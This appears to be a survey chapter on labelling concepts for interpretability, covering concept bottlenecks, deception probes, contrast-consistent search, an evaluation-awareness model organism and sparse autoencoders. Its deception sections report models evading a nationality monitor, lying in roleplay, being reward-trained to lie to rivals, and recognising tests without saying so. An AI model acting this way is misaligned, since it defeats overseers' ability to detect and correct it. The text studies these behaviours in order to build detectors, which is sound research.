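Concept bottleneck models need cheap labels even more. The *label-free concept bottleneck model*, a design from 2023, gets them from two other models, starting with a language model that proposes the concepts. Li and Huai (2026) follow the same procedure in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, and their example prompt asks for the most important features for recognising a goldfish.

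An image-text model such as CLIP then scores each image for each concept. It turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, and its training makes the lists for an image and a fitting caption similar. The score is the cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

where a is the list for the image, b is the list for the phrase and |a| is the length of a. If the image gives (3, 4) and "orange scales" gives (4, 3), the score is 24/25 = 0.96. If "feathers" gives (4, −3), the score is 0. The network learns to reproduce these scores, and a final linear layer predicts the class from them.

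In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) compared the resulting concept predictions with human annotations. For each concept, they averaged two F1 scores, one for detecting its presence and one for its absence. An F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the cases it should and most of the cases it flags are right. The table also includes their own hybrid method, which uses CLIP and human annotations for 340 images.

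| Images | Score | Label-free | Hybrid, 340 annotated images | Every training image annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | Class | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Birds (CUB) | Concepts | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Celebrity faces | Class | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Celebrity faces | Concepts | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | Class | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Skin lesions | Concepts | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

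A bird concept is present in about 20% of cases, so a model that always answered "absent" would have an F1 score of 0.89 for absence and 0 for presence, an average of about 0.44. The label-free model scores only slightly higher, at 0.48, but identifies species almost as well as the model trained on full annotations. On the celebrity photographs, where the task is to predict gender from 39 other attributes, the label-free model does better than the fully annotated model, although its concepts are much less accurate.

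As with leakage, the final layer can use any numbers that differ between the classes, whatever they are named. Class accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concept labels are right. A user of the label-free bird model would usually get the right species, but often with a false explanation.

The hybrid method corrects the concepts using a *Gaussian process*, which predicts a new image's label mainly from human-annotated images with similar encodings. It assumes that the relation between two images weakens with the distance d between their encodings, in proportion to exp(−d²/2ρ²), where the length ρ is set by training. This factor is 0.61 at a distance of ρ and 0.01 at 3ρ. The prediction is uncertain where no annotated image is close, and the method uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts people should annotate next.

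The 340 bird images are about 7% of the training set. An ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on that many annotated images had a concept score of 0.70, so the encodings from CLIP helped considerably. If Debole and colleagues used the usual species-wide labels for CUB, part of the 0.82 may come from recognising the species. This problem does not affect the gains on the other datasets. For faces and skin lesions, a simple linear probe on encodings from another image model did as well as the Gaussian process, which suggests that the annotations matter more than the method used to extend them to other images.

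Li and Huai try to remove doubtful labels without human annotations. An object detector looks for each proposed concept in the image and reports its confidence t. Their method keeps the concept if t ≥ 1 − λ, so a larger λ lets more concepts in. To choose λ, they define three losses, which measure whether the selected concepts suit the image better than those of other classes, represent the full list for the class, and differ from one another. For each loss they take the smallest λ at which the average loss on N calibration images is at most

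α − (1 − α)/N,

where α is the loss they are willing to accept. The small correction allows for the limited number of images. With α = 0.2 and N = 1,000, the limit is 0.1992. They then use the largest of the three values of λ. This procedure, a form of *conformal prediction*, guarantees that the expected loss on new images from the same source is at most α.

In Li and Huai's illustration, a language model proposed "yellow eyes" for a bird that did not have them, and the method removed the label. The guarantee does not ensure that false labels are removed, because all three losses come from the models' own similarity scores, and adding a concept to the selection can never raise any of them, even if the concept is absent from the image. The guarantee therefore limits only how much the selection leaves out. A false label is removed only if the detector's confidence is below the threshold, and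 a detector can be confidently wrong. Li and Huai report better class accuracy on CUB than an earlier method, 75.5% compared with 74.4%, but the label-free results show that class accuracy reveals little about the concepts.

### A comparison of automated labellers

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared several automated ways to label data for probes. Their probes predict whether a language model has answered a question correctly, using signals from inside the model. To train them, the researchers needed to know which answers were correct, and they tried three kinds of labeller:

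- Rouge counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. It would mark "the USA" wrong if the reference were "United States".
- AlignScore is a trained model that scores whether two texts are factually consistent.
- The language model Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite acted as a judge.

On three sets of questions, the probes trained on Gemini's labels consistently had the highest AUROC.

The researchers changed the training labels but kept the test labels the same. By their description, Gemini had also supplied the test labels. This gives the probes trained on Gemini's labels an advantage, because they can gain accuracy by learning Gemini's mistakes. It is unclear from this comparison alone how much of their lead comes from better labels.

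In a separate check without this flaw, a human annotator judged 100 answers from each set, using web searches where necessary, and the researchers counted how often each labeller agreed with the annotator.

| Labeller | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rouge (longest shared sequence) | 85% | 55% | 95% |
| AlignScore | 87% | 60% | 95% |
| Gemini | 98% | 94% | 97% |

Gemini's labels are clearly better on the first two sets. On PopQA, its lead over the others is two answers in 100, which could be chance. Its labels are probably the best of the three, as Srey and colleagues conclude, although the probes' scores may exaggerate the benefit. The labelling task was also easy, because there was a reference answer, which concepts such as envy lack, and the judge mostly had to recognise a paraphrase.

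### Work that remains for people

Language models remove most of the work of writing examples and applying labels, but someone still has to decide what each label means. Abdelwahab and colleagues began with a draft definition of each concept. They labelled examples independently, using both the draft and their intuition, then looked for features they had relied on but not written down. Each definition took two or three rounds to settle. Their final definition of ambition was a character's desire to achieve a goal, higher status or result through effort, skill or courage.

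The researchers then adjusted the labelling prompt until GPT-4o matched more than 90% of at least 360 human labels for each concept. Four annotators labelled examples of ambition and envy, and agreed with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.75. The researchers dropped examples without a confident human label, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o labels borderline cases. They also admit that some examples were quite subjective and that they do not know how many errors the human labels contain.

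Srey and colleagues found that their probes became useful with about 128 to 256 labelled examples, and that more examples brought only modest gains for the most informative signals. If the same held for ambition, the human labels that Abdelwahab and colleagues collected to check GPT-4o would have been enough to train a probe directly. The language model would still have been valuable for producing varied examples and rare cases, but it would not have saved much labelling.

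A precise definition can also hide a dispute about what the concept means. The study's definition of democracy includes equal rights, the rule of law and accountable leaders. Someone who thinks democracy is simply majority rule would label some of the 10,270 examples differently.

In the emotion study, nobody wrote definitions, so the stories show what Claude associates with each emotion word. This may help find the model's own representation, since the labels and the activations come from the same network. But if Claude uses "brooding" differently from most people, the vector will reflect Claude's usage, and more stories by Claude would not reveal the difference.

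The vectors also don't match the instruction that produced them. The stories are about a character who feels the emotion, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether it belongs to a character, the user or the assistant. High activation of "desperate" is therefore not enough to conclude that the assistant is desperate, even in the study's functional sense.

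A labelling model may also lack the knowledge needed to label a concept. Srey and colleagues had Gemini label factual claims about books without any reference text, then compared a sample of 104 with human labels. Gemini had labelled every claim true. The researchers used GPT-5.4-Mini instead, and its labels marked about nine in ten claims about books as correct. A labeller that labels every claim true can therefore look about 90% accurate, although its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.

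On the skin images, where the concepts are seven types of lesion, the label-free model's concept predictions had an AUROC of 0.56, close to guessing. CLIP evidently could not connect the names of the lesions with their appearance. Yet with human labels for 340 images, the hybrid method reached 0.88 from CLIP's encodings. The encodings therefore contained much of the information needed to identify the lesions, but a description in words was not enough to extract it.

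## Concepts whose presence nobody can check: deception and belief

A dermatologist can label a skin lesion that CLIP fails to recognise, but no expert can label deception in the same way. A rater can tell whether a comment is toxic from the comment and some context. Judging whether an answer is deceptive also requires knowing whether the speaker believed it and what the speaker hoped to achieve, because the same sentence can be a lie, a mistake or a line in a play. When the speaker is a language model, belief and intention are what the probe is meant to reveal, so the researcher would already have to know them to label the examples.

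In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the main obstacle to research on detecting deception is that researchers do not yet have examples of *strategic deception* that they can label with confidence. Strategic deception means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. They say a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief helps to predict its behaviour.

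### What a deceptive-looking answer may be instead

Behaviour that looks like deception may be a reflex. A dog that has learned to whine at the door may mislead its owner, who thinks it needs the toilet when it wants to play in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably repeating what has worked before rather than acting on a view of what the owner believes.

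Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a language model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It might have been planning to hide its reasons, or it might just have learned a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit because the training was so narrow, but nobody can tell from the summaries alone.

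An apparent lie may also be fiction. MASK, a benchmark of honesty in language models, has a scenario in which the model plays a secret service agent with a security incident to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the documents were safe, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the author of such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher. The question may itself have drawn attention to the artificiality, so it is uncertain how the model interpreted the scene while playing it.

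Some apparent lies may be clumsy attempts to follow instructions. In an early version of one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to create a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. If a model gets the question wrong only under this pressure, the test counts the answer as a lie. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to do. Smith and colleagues say the model may instead have intended to deceive but not been capable enough to leave out the explanation.

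Finally, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini was very hard to talk out of this. After the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always led it to call itself Gemini again. "Pretend you are Qwen" also did not have the same lasting effect as "You are Qwen". If the prompt did change the model's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" is false but sincere, and a researcher would be wrong to label it a lie.

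### Ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels and find none sufficient alone. One is to ignore intentions and look for any statement the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to produce, and a detector for them would also help detect deception. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether to include lines spoken in character.

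Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an explicit plan to deceive in that text makes the label clear. But if the labels rely on these plans, every labelled lie will come with one, and a probe may learn to detect the wording of plans. Any deception that the model did not spell out will be labelled honest. Smith and colleagues also expect that more capable models may be able to deceive without writing anything down.

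Researchers could instead study models at work on real tasks, where a model's actions can contradict its statements. Such a contradiction is better evidence of belief than two conflicting statements, since nothing about the statements shows which one the model believes. However, behaviour outside a controlled test has many possible explanations, and Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible in 2025 that the models of the time never deceived strategically in such settings. Researchers could also train the detector on simple lies and hope that it generalises to strategic deception, but they can't check whether it does without labelled cases of strategic deception.

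The argument shows only that a high score on the existing tests is weak evidence that a detector would catch a scheming model; the detector may still work. Smith and colleagues think these difficulties can be overcome, for instance by checking how a model's behaviour changes when its audience's beliefs change, as with the sceptical dog owner. Researchers can also settle for a narrower label if they draw an equally narrow conclusion.

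### Instructed lies

Researchers often use whether they told the model to lie as a proxy label for deception, because it is easier to observe. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) labels the instructed half of its data this way. In the other half, the model had only an incentive to deceive and produced relatively few fabrications, which helps explain why researchers turn to instructions.

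Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often this proxy is right. Let d₁ be the share of answers that are lies when the instruction is to be honest, and d₂ the share when the instruction is to deceive. If the two instructions are equally common, the proxy agrees with "the model lied" at the rate

½[(1 − d₁) + d₂].

With d₁ = 0.04 and d₂ = 0.80, this is 0.88. The other 12% are the cases in which the model disobeyed, so the errors are not random. A probe that detects the instruction will match every label, as the swearing probe did in the toxicity example.

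There is some evidence that probes for deception detect the instruction a model was given. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance, while the choice of training data explained 2.5%. The paper takes this to mean that the probes detect an intent to deceive, but the figures are equally consistent with probes that detect the instruction itself. In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted responses that made no claim about the fact in question and so could not be lies, and probes could still distinguish which instruction had come before.

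Deception probes may also be detecting style. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) concludes that probes trained on a narrow set of examples seem to rely on hedging, shorter responses and changes of tone. Probes trained on more varied styles generalised better, so the activations probably hold some information about deception beyond these stylistic cues.

The problem is milder for psychologists who study human lies, because they can sometimes check whether a person is lying. If volunteers describe an object or commit a mock crime, the researcher knows which of their statements are true. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of work on software that detects lies in text. Only 36 reports used labels that could be verified this way. Another 110 relied on telling people to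 lie or be truthful, with little control over what they made up, and 75 inferred lies from evidence such as court decisions or raters' impressions.

The average accuracy was 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The kind of label was associated with large differences in accuracy, even after adjustment for other features of the studies:

| Source of the label | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Statements that researchers could verify | 82.2% |
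| Instructions to lie or be truthful, not verified | 87.9% |
| Inference from plausible evidence, such as court decisions | 77.0% |
| Inference from weak evidence, such as people's impressions | 12.8% |

Loconte and colleagues suggest that instructions may inflate accuracy by separating truths from lies too cleanly. In reality, people mix true details into their lies and false details into honest accounts. The comparison is between different datasets, so other differences between them may also contribute. The last figure is far below chance, so it does not measure how well such detectors work. Almost all of the weakest labels came from naturally occurring online text, so the analysis could not separate the effect of the label from that of the source.

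### When two labels always agree

The same difficulty can arise for a probe in an extreme form, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*. In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
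| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The model is honest in conversations with allies, so the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same there. If a researcher trains a probe for the true bit on these conversations, the training data are identical to those for a probe of the prescribed answer. The researcher cannot tell which of the two the probe has learned from data on allies alone, however much they collect.

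Conversations with rivals separate the prescribed answer from the bit, because on those trials the two are always opposite. A probe's AUROCs for the two must therefore add up to 1, so it cannot rank the trials well by both.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every trial in the evaluation. At the last layer, the probe trained on allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same trials, so the model had not learned to remove the truth from its activations. As with disc colours in Othello, no weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role gives the truth for all four combinations of the two. The second probe must therefore have used something else in the activations.

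The probe may only have found a copy of the bit, which the prompt states outright. Jayabahu also made the model work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In an instructed version of Gemma-2-9B, the probe trained on both roles stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which is hard to explain by direct copying. But no model lied reliably in this harder game, so the main result has not been reproduced there. The probe trained on both roles also had about twice as many training examples. Steering with its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful in the reward-trained Gemma, so the model may represent the bit without using this direction to decide what to report.

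A good score on honest examples does not reveal the ambiguity. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B using one wording of the instructions. One probe had been trained on that wording and the other on a different wording. Both were right on every held-out ally trial, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively. The remedy is to include labelled lies in the training data, which a researcher can do in a game but not with a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

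Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found similar confusions in probes from earlier studies. They collected 8,916 responses from three language models, which answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and in the role of a flat-earther, a medieval physician or one of 13 other characters. Under their definition, a statement is a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, even if the statement suits the character. They chose this definition because a falsehood may do a user the same harm whatever caused it.

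In these data the system prompt reveals the label, because only the characters say false things. The researchers therefore also placed the true answers after the characters' prompts, as if the characters had given them. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly on this version of the data.

They then built three sets of examples in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it: obeying instructions, being a likely response, or agreeing with the character's beliefs. To test obedience, they gave the model a sum such as 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]". A probe for truth should score "(13)" higher, while a probe for obedience should score "[11]" higher. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the tests.

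Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on elementary facts, adding answers that conflict with instructions so that the true answer would not always be the obedient one. The probe passed all three tests, which is good evidence that better training data help. But the same team designed the probe and chose the confounders, and there may be other confounders that nobody has thought to test.

### Contrast-consistent search

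When labels are hard to get, a researcher might instead look for truth by its logical properties. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this called *contrast-consistent search*, which uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The researcher starts with yes/no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The network processes both texts. The most obvious difference between their activations is the last word, so the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. A linear probe then turns the two results into probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "No" text is true. Training minimises the average over all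 questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, since without it the probe could get zero loss by outputting 0.5 for everything. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25, and if they are 1 and 0, it is zero.

Across ten datasets, contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that the method could find knowledge stored in a model even when the model's output is false.

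The method still uses some labels. Swapping "true" and "false" leaves the loss of a consistent probe unchanged, so Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment was more accurate on the test questions, though they describe how one could avoid this in principle. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) points out that researchers also need labels to measure the probe's accuracy.

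Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, raised a more serious objection. Take any yes/no feature of a question, for example whether it has more than ten words, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0 = 0.

This probe perfectly meets the method's standard but is unrelated to truth. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express a given feature, and training may happen to find a probe that tracks truth first.

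Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method on film reviews that it could sort into positive and negative, adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned her opinion. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's views only in general, so the model had to infer her answer. Almost half of the probes still learned what Alice would say about texts on companies.

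Alice's case is the most damaging for deception research. Her opinions are as logically consistent as the truth, since she cannot think a review is both positive and not positive. Checking for consistency therefore cannot distinguish the model's own knowledge from its information about a character's beliefs, a distinction that roleplay makes hard to label.

Later work has made the method easier to diagnose but has not solved this problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove prominent but irrelevant features before the search. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) finds a set of directions and measures how consistent each one is, so a researcher can see when several features fit but still has to decide which one represents truth.

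*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) instead looks for a set of consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. To show the method's limits, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without giving the model this definition. The method did no better than guessing. It can recover only a concept that is already salient to the model, and a researcher's own idea of fairness or honesty may not be.

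Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested contrast-consistent search and other methods under less favourable conditions. On political statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when prompted for factual accuracy. The researchers also used training sets with nearly all examples of one kind, and mixed mathematical problems with value judgements that have no correct answer. No method performed reliably well. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples of an easier task, only partly helped.

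### Model organisms

Researchers can also train a model to have a known hidden trait, then test whether a detection method finds it. Such a model is called a *model organism*. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the state in which a model recognizes that it is being tested but does not say so. This state is as hard to label as deception, because asking the model would change the input, and knowing that a question came from a benchmark does not show that the model recognized it as a test.

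The researchers generated 164,470 documents about a fictional company whose X100 models add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-27B on these documents, and it began to use the sign. It also discussed at length whether it was being tested, so they trained it further on examples with such passages edited out of the reasoning. They then labeled each answer by whether it contained §.

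The researchers checked the label by telling the model in the system prompt that it was an X100 and, in some runs, that it was being evaluated.

| Type of prompt | § without a hint | § when told it is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Conversations with real users (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Harmful tasks with tools (AgentHarm) | 0.0% | 6.3% |

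When Donnelly and colleagues told the model that it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset they tried. The sign therefore depends on the idea of an evaluation and not only on the format of exam questions. But a missing § is poor evidence that the model is unaware of being evaluated. In the last row, the prompt had told it outright, and it still left out the sign in more than nine cases out of ten. They attribute these omissions to the unfamiliar format of tasks with tools.

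The label also covers only some kinds of awareness. The sign tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen model had remarked that it was facing a test question (rank correlation 0.42). The correlation was slightly negative (−0.09) for remarks that somebody seemed to be testing the model's behaviour.

Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether ten linear probes built on the original model could predict the sign before it appeared. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets and was indistinguishable from chance on two of them. Another probe reached 0.931 on one dataset, but the prompts in that dataset began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Methods that translate activations into words were also unreliable.

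The researchers conclude that current methods are not ready to detect this kind of awareness. The low scores could also come partly from the label. The model seldom marks suspicion about a harmful request with §, so a probe that correctly detected such suspicion would look wrong. Steering with the direction of one probe that predicted § poorly still raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%.

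It is also unclear how far results from a model organism apply to ordinary models. Smith and colleagues had hoped that model organisms would solve the labelling problem but came to think that they do not. Fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so it may produce a reflex instead of the belief the researcher wanted. Training on invented documents sometimes implants a belief and sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible. To find out whether it worked, a researcher needs the same tests of belief that they would need for an ordinary model.

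Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one organism made from one base model, and that its awareness is not entirely hidden, because the § in its answers expresses it. To produce that sign, their model has to carry its judgement about the prompt through to the answer, while an ordinary model that detects a test may have no need to. A method that fails on the organism may therefore still be worth trying on other models, and success would show only that the method can find a trait researchers put there.

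## Concepts found without labels and named afterwards

Researchers can search for concepts that nobody chose in advance by looking for recurring patterns in a network's activations and then working out what the patterns mean.

### Matrix factorisation in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* used *non-negative matrix factorisation* to look for concepts beyond its own list. Each layer of AlphaZero's network has 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, none of them negative. The method looks for a small set of patterns, or *factors*, that can be added together to approximate the 256 numbers for any square.

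Suppose a layer had only three numbers per square and the factors were (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A square with the numbers (4, 1, 3) would then be twice the first factor plus once the second. The researchers took the activations for 10,000 positions and stacked them into a matrix Z with one row per square, 640,000 rows in all. They then looked for matrices Ω and F, with no negative entries, that minimise

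‖Z − ΩF‖².

F contains the factors, and Ω records the weight of each factor for each square. Because no values are negative, factors cannot cancel each other out, which makes it easier to see each one as a part of the whole. The researchers used 36 factors for each of the 20 layers, 720 in total.

To interpret a factor, the researchers shaded each square of a board by the factor's weight there, and did this for 50 random positions. One factor in the first layer marked possible diagonal moves, but only up to three squares towards one corner of the board. The short range fits the network's design, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, so a long bishop move takes several layers to work out. A factor in the third layer counted the opponent's pieces that could move to each square. Another seemed to mark good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended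 queen.

Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. The researchers may have used the wrong number of factors, or the later layers may no longer store information about a square at that square. Some factors may also be too complex to understand without tracing how the network builds them from earlier ones. The successful readings held in most, but not all, of the 50 positions. The researchers would treat a reading as definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input.

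A related analysis shows why they were careful. Using 1.4 million positions, they calculated which pieces tend to be on the board when a particular number in the activation is high. One number in the first layer, located at the central square e4, tended to be high when there was a row of three pieces just below that square, and also when there were rooks in the corners. It cannot be responding to the rooks, because in the first layer only the squares next to e4 can affect it. The correlation with rooks arises because the row of three occurs mostly in openings, when the rooks have not yet moved. In a deeper layer, where a number can depend on the whole board, the network's design would not have ruled out a response to the rooks.

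### Sparse autoencoders

For language models, researchers have tried much larger sets of patterns. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation x into a list z that gives the strength of every item, with most strengths at zero. Its decoder multiplies each item's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the loss that training minimises:

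‖x̂ − x‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the strengths, like the one the chess researchers applied to their probes' weights. Another version drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths. The dictionary can have more items than the activation has numbers, because a large collection of texts covers many concepts even though any one passage contains few of them.

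The loss rewards a short description of each activation, and the shortest description need not use the concepts people would choose. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if a picture shows a square, and the second is 1 if the shape is red. Every picture in the data shows a square, and some squares are red. The table compares two dictionaries, each with two items whose directions have length 1.

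| Items in the dictionary | Total strength for a plain square, (1, 0) | Total strength for a red square, (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Square" (1, 0) and "red" (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| "Square" (1, 0) and "red square" (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but training favours the second because it has a smaller penalty. The second dictionary resembles the language Wittgenstein imagined, which had names only for combinations of colours. Its "square" item stays at zero for red squares. Because of this effect, which researchers call *feature absorption*, an item with an accurate-sounding name can miss many of the cases the name covers.

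Several dictionaries may have almost the same loss, in which case the loss gives no basis for choosing between them. A second training run from a different random start can produce different items, and a larger dictionary can split one item into several narrower ones, so a list of discovered items is one possible inventory of what the network represents.

The method also assumes that each concept has its own direction, which the Othello example gives reason to doubt. An autoencoder could learn 64 features, one for "my disc" on each square, without learning a feature for "my disc" in general.

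### Naming an item

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions, and their meanings have to be worked out afterwards. Large dictionaries have too many directions for people to interpret by hand, so researchers usually use a language model. They show it texts that activate a direction strongly and texts that activate it weakly, and ask what the first group has in common. To check the proposed name, they have a language model use it to label other texts, then compare the labels with how strongly each text activates the direction.

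Some names look convincing. Peng and colleagues show an item named "Byzantine Empire" that is strong on passages in English, French and Spanish, so it evidently does not depend on particular English words. Other names are easier to dispute. An item from speeches in the US Congress is named "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress", and most of the passages shown fit it. But one passage is the saying that evil triumphs when good men do nothing, and another only suggests doing something as a way to raise something. "Talk about doing something or nothing" would suit these passages at least as well.

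To choose between the two names, a researcher needs texts that fit only one of them, such as a complaint about congressional delay that avoids the word "do", or a recipe that tells the cook to do nothing for ten minutes. Someone then has to label those texts, so naming brings back the labelling problem in a harder form. In a probing study, the researcher starts with one concept and looks for confounders. Here, any feature that the strongest texts share could be the name, so the researcher doesn't know at the start which features are confounders.

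A name based only on the texts that produce the strongest responses can also be too narrow. If a feature responds to 1,000 texts and the top 20 are about dogs, "dogs" is the natural name, but the other 980 might include texts about wolves, foxes and cats. Testing the name on texts that produce weaker responses as well would reveal this, but only if the labels are reliable.

### Checking names against the rules of chess

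In chess, researchers can write a program to test whether a name fits a concept. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They used close relatives of the sparse autoencoder that imitate what each part of the network computes instead of reconstructing an activation. For selected items, they looked at the squares where each item was most active, chose a name and wrote a rule to match it. *Precision* is the share of an item's activations for which the rule holds. *Recall* is the share of cases where the rule holds in which the item is active.

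| Name of the item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| Opponent's piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Opponent's queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square of the same colour as the king's | 100% | 8.6% |

Half the board has the same colour as the king's square, so an item active at random would have a precision of about 50% for the last name, which makes a precision of 100% informative. But the item is inactive on more than nine in ten of the squares its name covers, so the name leaves out whatever distinguishes the few squares where it is active. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to concepts splitting into narrower items, which makes their rules too coarse. Absorption could also lower recall.

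These items are examples, so the table does not show what share of the dictionary has a readable meaning. Three chess players provided better evidence by rating items and ordinary network units from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations were. Items from the two kinds of dictionary averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while units averaged 2.05. The players also thought the items represented more complex ideas than the units did.

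The items helped to diagnose a mistake. In one position White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues removed the contributions of individual items, recorded how the probabilities changed, and traced the mistake to items that gave too much weight to the defensive role of a pawn on g2. Few people would have put that role on a list of concepts to probe for. However, this is only one position, and Lin and colleagues offer the explanation only as a possible mechanism.

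The rules in the table are hand-coded concepts, which make the game a good place to test the method. But there is no such rule for "criticizes inaction", so anyone who wants to test that concept must go back to human raters or a language model.

### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders have done badly in some direct comparisons, including two from 2025 that Peng and colleagues review. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained some classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and others on how strongly each item in an autoencoder's dictionary was active. The classifiers that used the autoencoder did no better, even when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the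 autoencoder did, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model bring up a chosen concept. After this research, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

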